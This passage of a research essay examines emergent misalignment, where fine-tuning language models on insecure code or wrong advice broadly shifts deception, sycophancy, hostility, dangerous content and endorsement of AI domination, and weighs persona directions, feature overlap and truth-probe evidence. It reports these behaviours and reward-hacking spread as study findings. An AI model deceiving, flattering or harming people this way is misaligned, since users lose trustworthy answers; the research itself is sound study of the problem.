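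In one control, Ministral-3-14B shifted by 0.275 after training on secure code, while no other control shifted by more than 0.090. Domingues and colleagues found that the secure-code set shares fewer than 5% of its prompts with the insecure-code set, so it is a looser control than it would be if the requests were identical, as they are usually described. For this model, at least, part of the effect may come from training on code of any kind.

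Unlike good answers to ordinary questions, which are very familiar to a model, the harmful datasets are strange as well as harmful. Gupta and colleagues separated strangeness from harm by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, on odd but harmless data. One set contained 5,000 exchanges expressing unpopular tastes in art, music and architecture. The other contained 200 sensible answers that all mentioned excrement, for instance as manure or medical stool samples. They then asked each of Betley's eight questions 150 times. Of the coherent answers, 5.88% were misaligned after training on the first set and 4.52% after the second. Gupta and colleagues compare these rates with the 4.01% another team reported after training on misaligned code.

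Hao and Andrews found something similar with more ordinary data. They fine-tuned a small Qwen model on several benign datasets, and the standard method also classed it as misaligned. After reading the answers themselves, they concluded that the method overestimates the effect because it counts kinds of response that are not really emergent, though some misalignment remained.

So a rate of around 5% after training on insecure code does not by itself show that the code's insecurity mattered. EMERGE's near-zero controls consist of normal good answers, so they don't test the effect of oddity. Its dataset library includes both of the odd subjects Gupta and colleagues used, but neither is among the thirteen in the main experiment. The larger shifts are harder to attribute to oddity, and a control as odd as the harmful data would show how much of them it explains.

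Differences in answer length can also mislead. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, fine-tuned a Qwen model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. At first the misalignment looked very shallow. About 40 safe examples sharply reduced the misalignment rate, and in one version of the experiment the second round of risky advice failed to raise it again. The researchers then noticed that the safe answers, which GPT-4o had written, were much longer than the risky ones. They report that once they matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared and they could misalign the recovered model again.

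Anyone who judged depth, in Arpaly and Schroeder's sense, by the first result would have called the disposition superficial, even though the length of the answers explained much of that result. Rao and colleagues worked with a single model, mainly on financial advice, so the effect of answer length may be smaller elsewhere, but checking for it takes little effort.

### Changed dispositions and lost competence

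A model that has forgotten some facts will give false answers even if it has no new tendency to mislead. Fine-tuning often causes this kind of damage, so Domingues and colleagues also gave every model three tests that need no judge: multiple-choice science questions, school mathematics problems, and instruction-following tasks that a program can check. If a model's average score fell by more than five percentage points while its misalignment rose, they flagged the result as doubtful.

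On average, Ministral-3-14B lost 6.7 points of competence and Gemma-3-4B lost 5.9, while the other six models stayed within 1.7 points of where they began. Loss of competence was at most weakly correlated with the shifts in hallucination, sycophancy, deception and discrimination, the four behaviours for which wrong answers might be simple mistakes. The strongest correlation was −0.27, for hallucination. The harmful datasets shifted those four behaviours by an average of 0.261, against −0.023 for the controls, although the two groups differed in competence by only 1.5 points.

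This is good evidence that lost knowledge does not explain most of the effect. But the test can also err in the other direction, since a model with a new disposition to answer wrongly would do badly on an exam even if it had forgotten nothing. Models trained on wrong legal advice lost 10.6 points on the science questions and only 0.3 on following instructions. They may have lost some science, or they may have carried the habit of giving wrong answers from law into science, which would be precisely the kind of spread that the researchers wanted to find. The score is the same in both cases. (Domingues and colleagues do leave out the most obvious instance, the 22.6 points that models lost in mathematics after training on wrong mathematics.)

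A separate problem is that EMERGE excludes incoherent answers, and every model produced more of them after fine-tuning. For Qwen3-8B, the share of coherent answers fell by 26.5 percentage points. The remaining items might therefore differ from those scored before fine-tuning, so EMERGE recalculated the shifts using only items with a usable answer both times. The ordering of the results did not change.

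### The range across models

The overall shift, averaged over the thirteen datasets, ranges from 0.565 to 0.001. The table shows it alongside four of the eight behaviours. The last number in each model's name is its size in billions of weights.

| Model | Overall | Deception | Anti-human | Dangerous content | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | 0.462 | 0.643 | 0.438 |
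| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | 0.354 | 0.275 | 0.127 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.408 | 0.235 | 0.172 | 0.223 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.587 | 0.241 | 0.083 | 0.116 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | 0.254 | 0.105 | 0.005 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.334 | 0.244 | 0.088 | 0.173 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | 0.066 | 0.032 | 0.011 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Model size does not explain the models' order. Ministral's lead is probably real, but some of it may reflect lost competence and the general effect of training on code. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned each model only once on each dataset, so nobody knows how much the figures would vary if the training were repeated.

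The zero for Qwen3.8-27B may reflect the model's design rather than resistance to corruption. The training changed the added weights, and the model took the tests normally, but its misalignment rate rose only from 0.135 to 0.137. The researchers suggest that the model's unusual design may be responsible. In the other models, the added weights act on attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each token to earlier ones, throughout the network. In Qwen3.8, they act on attention in only 16 of 64 layers, because the remaining layers use a different mechanism that the training did not change. If that explanation is right, the same data might still affect the model through more thorough fine-tuning.

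The case against a motive to harm rested on the refusals of the insecure-code GPT-4o. Rao and colleagues likewise found no strong effect when they gave their misaligned model a standard set of harmful requests. The results for dangerous content complicate this case, because Ministral shifted as much there, to within a thousandth, as on anything except hallucination and discrimination. The evidence against a motive to harm therefore applies only to the models that kept refusing, and a holist could make a better case about Ministral.

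Domingues and colleagues also cite reports of similar spread after reward hacking, both on harmless tasks and in realistic reinforcement learning, where a model learns from scores on its own attempts.

### Different profiles behind the same rate

Domingues and colleagues put Betley's eight questions to all 104 fine-tuned models to find out what a single rate leaves out. The rate from these questions tracked the size of the overall EMERGE shift fairly well, with a correlation of 0.84. A longer set of 56 questions reached 0.90.

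The eight questions were much worse at showing which behaviours had changed. Among 1,317 pairs of models whose rates on the eight questions matched, the largest difference on any one behaviour was typically 0.28, whereas sampling noise alone would give about 0.07. In 68% of the pairs, at least one behaviour differed by more than 0.20, and the largest difference was most often in deception. The differences were smaller among the most misaligned models, perhaps because models that behave badly everywhere have little room to differ.

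Betley's questions did not detect the effects of some training sets. Averaged over the eight open-weight models, training on insecure code produced a rate of 0.00 on these questions but shifted discrimination by 0.18. One set of wrong mathematics answers also produced a rate of 0.00 but shifted deception by 0.31. So a rate of 0.00 on Betley's questions does not show that a model's behaviour has stayed within its training domain.

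The spread is also uneven within the eight categories. In one group of sycophancy items, the user objects to the model's answer by saying, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Fine-tuning did not make the models more likely to back down (a shift of 0.005). On political questions where the user announces an affiliation, the models became considerably more likely to give the answer that matched it (a shift of 0.248). "Sycophancy" may be a label for several tendencies that training affects differently.

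### How many dimensions the shifts have

Eight behaviours could in principle change in eight unrelated ways, or rise and fall together as one. An appendix to the EMERGE study estimates where the truth lies. The calculation breaks the variation among the 104 models into components, each of which is a pattern of change across the eight behaviours, and works out the share *p* of the variation that each component explains. The effective number of dimensions is then

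D = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + … + p₈²)

D would be 1 if one component explained everything, and 8 if all eight explained equal shares (each *p* = 1/8). In EMERGE, the first three shares are 0.775, 0.098 and 0.041, and D is 1.63. Shuffling the behaviour labels to destroy any real relationship gave a D of 7.38, so sampling chance doesn't explain the low figure.

The main component raises all eight behaviours at once. The second consists largely of deception and the third largely of weapons-related risk, so these two behaviours vary partly independently of the others. For models trained on insecure code, the shift in deception did not rise with the overall shift (the correlation was −0.19), though eight models provide only weak evidence.

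The figure of 1.63 makes eight separate reflexes unlikely, but it is weak evidence for the holist's view that a single disposition lies behind the changes within a model. Domingues and colleagues first subtracted each dataset's average profile to remove the differences between kinds of training data. What remains is mostly the difference between models, some of which changed a great deal on nearly everything while others hardly changed. The strong common dimension is therefore evidence about how much models change. Anything that made training have a stronger effect on one model than on another would produce it, including the number of layers that the added weights reach.

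An uneven profile doesn't refute a unified disposition, since one aim can call for different behaviour in different situations. But the aim has to explain the profile, and general hostility explains some profiles badly. Gemma-4-31B shifted by 0.425 on deception and by no more than 0.066 on anything else. A holist could reply that a model with something to hide would lie and otherwise behave well. That would mean its lies protect something, which the deception items don't test, because they count any denial of a fact under pressure from the prompt. The items come from the MASK benchmark, and Gupta and colleagues object that it relies on role-play, which blurs the line between deceiving someone and following instructions.

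Gupta and colleagues class measurements of this kind as behavioural evidence, which supports claims about how often a behaviour occurs in a given setting, according to a given judge. Claims about why it occurs require interventions and tests of rival explanations. One rival explanation, which *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) investigates, is that the behaviour appears wherever the original model already represented the context as similar to the training data.

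## Checking whether correlated features explain the spread

Researchers have found that a few directions in representation space control much of the hostile behaviour in fine-tuned models. Holists can say that this is what a motive looks like in a network, while deflationists can say that training has merely amplified some properties of the text.

### Features that control the hostility

Wang and colleagues found the toxic persona direction by screening the directions in their dictionary. They measured how active each one was on 44 test questions, before and after fine-tuning GPT-4o on bad advice, and selected 1,000 whose activity had risen. They then added each of these to the activations of the unmodified GPT-4o. Ten directions produced the most misalignment, and subtracting them from fine-tuned models reduced it. The toxic persona direction was the strongest of the ten. Among the models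 in the study, the rise in its activity separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones without error.

Of the other nine, several respond to sarcasm and one responds to scathing reviews, so not all of them look like malice. Adding the toxic persona made the model recommend illegal acts more often but didn't increase its factual errors, whereas adding one of the sarcasm directions did cause factual errors. Models trained on different data showed different mixtures of the ten, and no model's pattern of bad behaviour matched the pattern from any single direction. Wang and colleagues found that the cosine similarities between the persona directions were well above those of random directions, but the directions were not equivalent. So the "one underlying state" of the holist argument may be a group of related states.

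Similar features exist in other models. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) compared four open-weight models before and after fine-tuning. Features for sarcasm, deception and manipulation strengthened, while features for safety and the assistant's identity weakened. Steering with single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in aligned models and returned misaligned models nearly to normal. The researchers then searched a million web documents for the texts most closely tied to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

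Steering shows that a direction helps cause the behaviour, but not what kind of cause it is. Drunkenness, one of the earlier counterexamples, would pass the same test, since alcohol makes people ruder and they become polite again as they sober up.

### A shared direction and an easier solution

Anna Soligo and three colleagues, in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), found a direction in a simpler way. As Wang and colleagues describe it, they averaged a misaligned model's activations over its misaligned answers, did the same for its aligned answers, and took the difference. Adding this direction to an aligned model made it misaligned. They also removed it from other misaligned models, which researchers call ablation. If *d* is the direction, scaled to length 1, and *h* is a list of activations, ablation replaces *h* with

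h − (h · d) d

so that nothing is left along *d*. Models that had learned from different datasets became better aligned when the researchers ablated this one direction. Directions from different datasets mostly had cosine similarities above 0.8, according to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*.

This seems to support a common cause, perhaps one that recurs across models. But *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) points out that similar directions could come from different network components in different models.

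Soligo's team later asked why the behaviour spreads. A model trained on bad medical advice could fit its examples by giving bad advice only about medicine (a narrow solution) or about everything (a general one). Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the general solution was much easier to reach, on measures of efficiency and stability.

Zhang and colleagues looked for narrow solutions by fine-tuning a Qwen model on risky financial advice and varying how the size of the training steps rose and fell. They hoped that some run would fit the advice as well as the others but behave better elsewhere. On 24 of their harmfulness questions, one run appeared to beat another by about 15 points out of 100 while fitting the training data at least as closely. On all 320 questions, the largest such advantage was about two points, so the earlier gap was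 probably noise.

One plausible reason is that a narrow solution has to include a condition: the model must give bad answers to medical questions and normal answers to everything else. The general solution needs only the bad answers. A holist might say that people are similar, since it is easier to become callous in general than only in certain situations. But if unconditional changes are generally easier to learn, a change of tone should spread widely too. That is a reason to keep the figure for a general shift high, like the 80% in the earlier calculation with invented numbers, and a high figure makes spread weaker evidence for a motive.

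### How a push along one feature moves another

Deflationists also need to explain why training on insecure code should affect anything like malice. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry*, offer an explanation they call gradient spillover. It starts from superposition, the idea that a model represents more features than its space has dimensions. The features cannot all be perpendicular, so some overlap.

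Suppose that a list of activations *h* is roughly a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by its current strength:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Fine-tuning on insecure code rewards activations that point further along the insecure-code direction. Call the size of that push α. The change in the activations is then

Δh ≈ α d_insecure

To find out what this does to another feature *j*, such as toxicity, take the dot product of the change with that feature's direction:

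Δf_j ≈ d_j · Δh ≈ α (d_j · d_insecure)

If both directions have length 1, the dot product in brackets is their cosine similarity, and

Δf_j ≈ α cos θ

Features work like the compass points in the earlier example of arrows on a sheet of paper. In Gemma-2 2B, a small Google model, the similarity between insecure-code and toxic features was 0.209, compared with 0.047 between secure-code and toxic features. A push of 10 units towards insecure code would therefore raise toxicity by about 2.1 units, while the same push towards secure code would raise it by about 0.5.

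Both figures are averages of the highest similarities between the 100 features that Minegishi and colleagues selected as most closely associated with each category. Taking only the highest similarities inflates the result. The best match among 100 random directions would have a cosine of around 0.05 in a space of about 2,300 dimensions, the size of Gemma-2 2B's. The secure-code figure is about what chance would produce, and the insecure-code figure is roughly four times as large. The overlap looks real, but 2.1 units is the effect on the nearest toxic features, and most others would move less.

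The derivation describes how a push affects a model's activations, but it also leaves out why a push learned on programming requests should still occur when someone asks about their husband. Zhang and colleagues partly answer this. They recorded how fine-tuning changed the activations for training prompts and for unrelated test prompts. A combination of 128 patterns of change from the training prompts reproduced the changes for the test prompts with a cosine similarity of about 0.7 to 0.9. The activations for test prompts that most resembled the training prompts before fine-tuning tended to change in the most similar ways.

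It is less certain why insecure code should lie near toxicity. Minegishi and colleagues suggest that features which occur together end up close together, and that people discuss bad coding practices on informal forums where the language is often heated. They offer this as an intuition and do not count how often bad coding practices and heated language appear together.

### Similarity as a predictor across models

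If spillover explains the hostility, models with a greater overlap between insecure code and toxicity should be more hostile. Minegishi and colleagues fine-tuned five models, asked them Betley's eight questions and counted the misaligned answers. None of the models gave misaligned answers before fine-tuning.

| Model | Similarity of insecure code to toxicity | Similarity of secure code to toxicity | Misaligned answers after insecure code | Misaligned answers after secure code |
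|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 0.209 | 0.047 | 97 | 56 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0.173 | 0.044 | 63 | 16 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.139 | 0.051 | 6 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.303 | 0.045 | 35 | 11 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 0.168 | 0.076 | 81 | 11 |

In every model, insecure code is closer to toxicity than secure code is, and it produces more misaligned answers. Among the three Gemma models, lower similarity also goes with fewer misaligned answers. But the other two models don't fit this pattern. Llama has by far the highest similarity but fewer misaligned answers than three of the other four models. OpenAI's gpt-oss has a lower similarity than Gemma-2 9B but more misaligned answers. Across all five models, the correlation between similarity and misaligned answers is 0.03, practically zero.

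A deflationist can reply that the similarities come from different autoencoders, so a 0.3 in Llama may not be comparable to a 0.3 in Gemma. That is fair, but then only three models, all from one family, support the claim that similarity predicts which models turn hostile. Even within Gemma, the smallest model gave 56 misaligned answers after training on secure code, more than half as many as after insecure code, although secure code is no closer to toxicity than chance. Something besides this overlap must have contributed to those answers, which is another reason to run benign controls.

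Comparing datasets within one model works better. For Gemma-2 2B, the similarity to toxicity was 0.254 for wrong health advice, 0.270 for wrong career advice and 0.280 for wrong legal advice, all higher than for insecure code. All three also led to more misaligned answers (297, 419 and 347, respectively) than insecure code did (97). The two rankings match except that career and legal advice are swapped.

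"Toxic" may also not be the right feature to look at. The researchers identified toxic features from texts with high toxicity scores, and the words these features promote are mostly obscenities and insults. But of the misaligned answers they reproduce, one proposes starting a cult to spread the model's ideology, another says that women should keep to domestic roles, and neither contains a swear word. The features that matter may be close to the ones that promote swearing, but distinct from them.

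Minegishi and colleagues got a more practical result by filtering the training data. They mixed secure and insecure code, removed the half of the examples whose representations lay closest to the toxic features, and fine-tuned Gemma-2 2B on the rest. Misaligned answers fell from 87 to 57, a drop of 34.5%. Removing half the examples at random left 84. When another language model chose dangerous-looking examples to remove instead, 59 remained, only two more than when filtering by closeness to the toxic features.

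The filter seems to have picked out particular examples, not simply thrown out all the insecure code. If it had thrown out all the insecure code, the filtered model should predict such code worse than the model trained on a random half. It did no worse, with a perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts a text) of 1.760, compared with 1.766 for the other model. The researchers still call their evidence primarily correlational, because they did not move two features closer together or further apart and then see whether the hostility changed.

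*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports a result that fits spillover less well. Nadaf calculated how the first step of fine-tuning would change one 14-billion-weight Qwen model's preference for misaligned answers to unrelated questions. A step on insecure code pushed the model towards those answers, but a step on harmless chat pushed it slightly harder (a cosine of 0.0233 for chat, against 0.0192 for insecure code). Insecure code with its structure scrambled pushed harder still. If closeness to something bad were the whole explanation, harmless chat should have pushed least. The purpose of the code did make a small difference, as insecure code pushed about 7% harder than the same code with an educational purpose.

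### Distance from the training data

While gradient spillover compares features with one another, *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, by a team at the University of Chicago, compares contexts to see whether hostility fades as they become less similar to the training data.

The team tested this on 822 questions that real users had put to chatbots, selected because a model with instructions to be evil could give each of them an evil answer. For each question they took the original model's activations, *a*, and compared them with the average activations for the training prompts, μ:

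distance = 1 − cos(a, μ)

They then fine-tuned the model, asked it the questions and had GPT-5.4 score each answer for evil on a scale from 0 to 100. They sorted the questions by distance, put them in groups of up to 20 and averaged the scores in each group. They did this for 12 combinations of model and dataset, covering six models and four datasets. The average rank correlation between distance and evil was −0.73 (−1 would mean that the evil score fell with every increase in distance). Before fine-tuning it was −0.07.

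This is a strong result, mainly because the distances come from the model before it was trained to do anything wrong. It is somewhat weaker than it looks, though. Averaging over groups removes much of the variation between individual questions, so the correlation for single questions is probably weaker. The team also reports the layer with the strongest correlation in each model, though the pattern appears across many layers. When they measured straight-line distance instead of the angle, the correlation changed sign for Gemma-3 trained on insecure code, which they attribute to the unusual range of lengths among that model's activations.

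The team also checked whether open-endedness, the possible hidden trigger in Betley's eight questions, explains the pattern. For the medical, financial and sports advice datasets, open-ended questions were closer to the training data, so open-endedness may account for part of the correlation. For insecure code, there was no strong link between open-endedness and closeness to the training data.

The team added random tokens to the end of Betley's eight questions, which hardly changes what they mean. The evil scores for a question then varied by an average of 51 to 74 points, depending on the model. Distance predicted almost none of this variation, although a direction that the team had fitted to the models' scores on other questions predicted a fair amount. The simple version of the deflationary account therefore fails here, but the result is worse for the holist, because a disposition that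 belongs to the agent should not vary this much when the meaning of the question hardly changes.

Zhang and colleagues support the general claim with a different method. They recorded the activations of two Qwen models before fine-tuning and used them to predict how well aligned the answers to each question would be afterwards. The activations accounted for between 20% and 50% of the variation. That is substantial for a prediction that uses no information about the answers, but it leaves at least half of the variation unexplained.

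### Format, transfer and prompted personas

If similarity to the training data matters, changing the form of that data should change how far the hostility spreads, even if the content stays the same. The Chicago team took a set of bad medical advice and rewrote it as code. In one example, a user asks whether a new exercise routine affects their eligibility to donate blood, and the answer wrongly says it disqualifies them. The rewritten version puts the same false rule in a computer function. The team also rewrote a set of unpopular tastes as code, and insecure code as advice about programming. The code versions caused less misalignment than the advice versions in every model and dataset, by 52.5% on average.

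A holist who thinks the model learned to be malicious has to explain why the same malice spreads half as far when the model learns it from code. The holist may have an answer, since people also fail to apply in one setting what they learned in another. But the deflationary account predicted the result, because Betley's questions resemble requests for advice more than unfinished programs.

Format also affects whether there is one direction for misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* confirms that datasets in a similar format produce similar directions. In Olmo, an open model, the directions from medical and financial advice had an average cosine similarity of 0.77, but the directions from medical advice and insecure code were almost perpendicular (−0.04). In a Qwen model, the direction from medical advice was closer to the one from unpopular tastes (0.80) than to the one from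 the same medical advice written as code (0.46).

The team then tested whether ablating one model's misalignment direction from another would reduce misalignment in the second model. Olmo trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Ablating its own misalignment direction reduced the rate to 1.30%, but ablating the direction from the insecure-code version of Olmo raised it to 15.28%.

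This is strong evidence against a single direction that has the same effect in every misaligned model, at least for Olmo. It is harder to reconcile with the toxic persona, which rose in all of OpenAI's misaligned models, including the one trained on insecure code. The methods may explain the difference, because averaging over answers mixes together everything that distinguishes bad answers from good ones, including their format, while an autoencoder is designed to separate such things. A holist needs only one state within each model, and that state can differ between models, just as two spiteful people can have different brains.

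Finally, the team compared the fine-tuned models with models that had only been prompted. One prompt told the original model to be evil, and another showed it eight evil answers to Betley's questions. The team then measured the correlation between a question's distance from the insecure-code data and how evil the answer was, this time on 2,000 unselected questions.

| Model | Fine-tuned on insecure code | Instructed to be evil | Shown eight evil answers |
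|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | −0.856 | −0.079 | 0.228 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | −0.644 | −0.280 | −0.005 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | −0.645 | −0.663 | 0.773 |
| Gemma-3-27B | −0.836 | 0.693 | 0.720 |
| Average | −0.745 | −0.082 | 0.429 |

The team concludes that fine-tuning does something fundamentally different from giving a model an evil persona. The averages suggest this, but the average correlation for the evil instruction is close to zero only because Olmo's large negative correlation and Gemma's large positive one cancel out. For Olmo, the instruction produced almost the same correlation as fine-tuning did (−0.663 against −0.645).

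That figure is also a problem for the distance account. The instructed Olmo had received no training on insecure code, so a subject's similarity to that code cannot be what made its answers more or less evil. Perhaps Olmo gives evil answers more readily on some subjects than others, and those subjects happen to lie near the code. If so, the same could be true of the fine-tuned Olmo. Fine-tuning still differed from prompting, because it gave a clear negative correlation in all four models and prompting did not. This difference counts against treating the fine-tuned model as if someone had told it to be evil. It is weaker evidence against the theory that training selects a persona, since a persona acquired in training might well be strongest near the training data.

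All of the Chicago team's models went through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce sample answers. Wang and colleagues also produced broad misalignment through reinforcement learning, by giving OpenAI's o3-mini higher scores for wrong answers. It is not yet known whether distance from the training prompts also predicts o3-mini's hostility. This matters because developers use reinforcement learning heavily.

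### A representation of the speaker

The deflationary account so far treats the relevant features as properties of text, such as toxicity. Nadaf found evidence of something closer to a character, which supports the holist. He had a Qwen model read the same answer twice, once after the speaker was described as dangerously reckless and once after the same speaker was described as careful. Because the answer was identical, the difference in activations reflected the kind of speaker the model was representing. Across four subjects, these differences lay largely in the same small part of representation space, with an overlap of 0.513, compared with 0.0008 for random subspaces.

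Nadaf then removed this part of the space from the model's activations throughout fine-tuning. The rate of misaligned answers was 0.0%, compared with 27.7% without the removal. Removing a random part of the same size made no difference. Adding the reckless-speaker activations to the original model, without fine-tuning, produced misalignment rates of up to 45.4%.

These are interventions, so they give stronger causal evidence than Minegishi's correlations. They fit what Nadaf calls the inference account, in which training changes a general representation of the kind of author who gives such answers, and the change has effects wherever the model uses that representation. He contrasts this with an accumulation account, much like spillover, in which the breadth is a by-product of overlapping directions. He also found that a fixed amount of bad data caused more misalignment when he spread it over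 four subjects. That makes sense if the data serve as evidence about an author, because someone who is wrong about medicine, money and sport is more likely to be generally reckless than someone who is wrong about medicine alone.

The evidence is still thin. It comes from one researcher and one model. Removing the subspace also stopped the model from learning to give the bad advice it was being trained on, so the result can't show that the subspace is responsible for the spread in particular.

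### Whether a geometric cause excludes a motive

Holists can accept nearly all of this and still object to the conclusion. Human motives have a physical basis too. When a thirsty woman crosses the road to buy water, cells in her brain are responding to the concentration of her blood, and a physiologist could describe the whole process without mentioning what she wants. Nobody concludes that she doesn't want water. The two descriptions belong to different levels, and both can be true.

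Human motives also generalise by similarity. A child bitten by an Alsatian may become afraid of other large dogs, less afraid of small ones and not at all afraid of cats. Her fear weakens with distance from the original case, much as the hostility of the fine-tuned models does. The fear is still real, and she will take a longer route to school because of it. So a holist can say that directions, overlaps and distances are how a motive works in a language model.

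This reply works against anyone who argues that because the spread has a geometric cause, no motive lies behind it. The experiments are fairly good evidence that correlated features explain the spread, but they do not show that no goal structure lies behind it, because none of them tested for one.

But showing that a motive is possible does not by itself give a reason to believe in one. Reflexes also generalise by similarity. If a puff of air hits a person's eye each time a certain tone sounds, they will soon blink at the tone alone. They will also blink at similar tones, though less often as the pitch moves further away. This is the same pattern as the child's fear, but the blink has no aim behind it. Since both fears and blinks produce this pattern, it cannot show which of them the model's hostility resembles.

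Nadaf's measurements include a similar case in a language model. He also applied his method to writing style, such as formal versus casual language. The style directions overlapped across the four subjects even more than the speaker directions did (0.801 against 0.513). If training made a model more formal, it would therefore probably be more formal about medicine, money and everything else. Its formality would spread widely from a single geometric cause, even though formality is not a motive.

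The comparison with the thirsty woman also leaves out why people are so sure that she wants water. They infer it from how she adapts to circumstances. If the shop is closed she will try another, and if she remembers the bottle in her bag she won't cross the road at all. People don't rely on facts about her brain or the number of places where she drinks, and the physiological account doesn't weaken the evidence they do use. In the case of the insecure-code model, the spread was the main evidence for a motive, and the geometry explains much of the spread without one. The model could still have a motive, but the spread is no longer much of a reason to think so.

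Holists would do better to look at where the geometric predictions fail. A correlation of −0.73 leaves about half the variation between groups of questions unexplained, and some of that variation could in principle be due to an aim. A model that wanted to harm people should sometimes give dangerous answers to questions far from its training data, if it had evidence that the user would act on them. It should also give harmless answers to questions close to the training data when a harmful answer would achieve nothing. None of these studies tested for that pattern, which would depend on what the model believes about the user as well as on the subject of the question.

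## Checking whether the disposition shapes beliefs and reasoning

Besides making rude remarks, someone who comes to despise his neighbours usually starts to believe bad things about them, draws conclusions from those beliefs, and may come to see himself as a hard man. A rule of grammar, which Stich treated as isolated from belief, has no such effects. If a fine-tuned model's hostility is integrated, it should affect what the model treats as true, what it infers and what it says about itself.

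Sturgeon, Africa and Black tested the first two in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026). They use "belief" as shorthand for two measurements, one of a model's activations and one of its behaviour in conversation, and do not claim that a model literally believes anything.

### How a truth probe works

The first measurement uses a truth probe, a simple classifier that estimates from a model's activations whether a statement is true. Sturgeon and colleagues gave the model 800 true and 800 false statements of fact and recorded the activations *h* at the last token of each. A standard statistical method, logistic regression, then finds a direction *w* and a constant *b* for which the score

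s = w · h + b

tends to be high for the true statements and low for the false ones. The probe is therefore another direction in representation space, and researchers can use it to score new statements.

Raw scores from two different models are not comparable, so the researchers rescale them. If F is a model's average score for known falsehoods and T its average for known truths, the rescaled score is

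z = (s − F) / (T − F)

A typical falsehood then has a *z* of 0 and a typical truth has a *z* of 1. If F is −2 and T is +2, a false claim with a score of −0.88 has a *z* of 1.12 / 4, or 0.28, which puts it 28% of the way from false to true. The "lift" is how much training raises *z* for a set of false claims.

### Playing Darwin and giving bad advice

Sturgeon and colleagues compared emergent misalignment with several ways of getting a model to play someone from the past. They used 15 characters, including Charles Darwin, Marie Curie and a generic Athenian chronicler. The simplest methods were a prompt describing the character and a list of up to 32 biographical questions and answers. A third method fine-tuned the model on 300 answers written in character. The most thorough, Open Character Training, starts from a short document about the character's voice and outlook. It trains the model to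 prefer answers that fit the document over its own out-of-character answers, then trains it on self-descriptions in the character's voice.

For each character, the researchers collected 120 false claims that the person would probably have accepted and 120 false claims on similar topics that the person would have rejected. Darwin's first set included the claim that light travels through an invisible substance called the aether. The misaligned models had been trained on bad medical advice, and their test claims covered thirteen categories, from Holocaust denial to simple geography errors.

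The second measurement adapts tests from *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) of how deeply a model accepts a false fact that researchers have implanted. Sturgeon and colleagues wrote a false claim into the conversation as if the model had already made it. In one test, the user then objected, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In the other, the user asked a question whose answer depended on the claim. Another language model judged whether the first model stood by the claim in the first test and whether it reasoned from the claim in the second.

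The results for Llama 3.3 70B were as follows.

| Training | Lift towards "true" | Stood by the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on a character's answers | +0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Open Character Training | +0.12 or +0.20, depending on the layer | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The fine-tuned Darwin talks like Darwin but usually abandons its claim that the aether exists when someone objects, often while staying in character. By contrast, the misaligned model stood by false claims more than half the time after its training, up from at most 3% in any category before, and it usually reasoned from them too.

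Yet only 6% of the same Llama model's answers to 24 open-ended questions counted as misaligned, compared with 10% and 12.6% for two Qwen models. The two kinds of test measure different things, since a model can stand by a claim that it would never have volunteered. Counting only openly misaligned answers would have missed most of what the training changed.

This is the best evidence so far for the holist. Training the model on bad medical information changed how it represents claims about the Second World War, and it drew conclusions from false claims once they were in the conversation. The disposition's spread across contexts did not by itself show that it was connected to the model's beliefs and reasoning in this way.

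The amount of training does not explain the difference from role-play. The researchers trained Llama to be Ada Lovelace, the nineteenth-century mathematician, with the same settings and amount of training (7,049 examples' worth) as the misaligned model. In this comparison, the Lovelace model had a lift of 0.17 and the misaligned model had a lift of 0.44. The Lovelace model stood by its claims 3.3% of the time, compared with 45.8% for the misaligned model. But the training sets also differed in that the medical advice was wrong, while Lovelace's answers were not written to mislead anyone.

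### The claims that moved

The lift of 0.28 is an average for two of the thirteen categories, denial of historical atrocities (+0.29) and praise for the people who committed them (+0.27). The average for all thirteen is about 0.11. Conspiracy theories moved by 0.16, and claims that AI should dominate humans moved by 0.12, the same as claims that kindness is foolish. Endorsements of violence moved by only 0.03, which is odd if the model had acquired a hostility to people.

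The figures of 56% and 82% are different because they cover all thirteen categories. Sturgeon and colleagues report high rates in every category, including harmless factual controls such as the claim that K2 is the tallest mountain above sea level. Insisting on that claim is not malicious, and the researchers describe the result as a general rigidity about the model's own earlier claims.

The misaligned Llama stood by true statements only 35% of the time, so rigidity is not quite the right description either. The unmodified model did the reverse and defended truths more than falsehoods. Sturgeon and colleagues correctly conclude that a general refusal to back down cannot explain the results. But the misaligned model had learned from thousands of wrong answers and may have acquired a general habit of giving them, which is a simpler explanation than commitment to a new worldview. Standing by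 a falsehood and backing down from a truth are both wrong answers, and a conclusion drawn from a falsehood usually is too.

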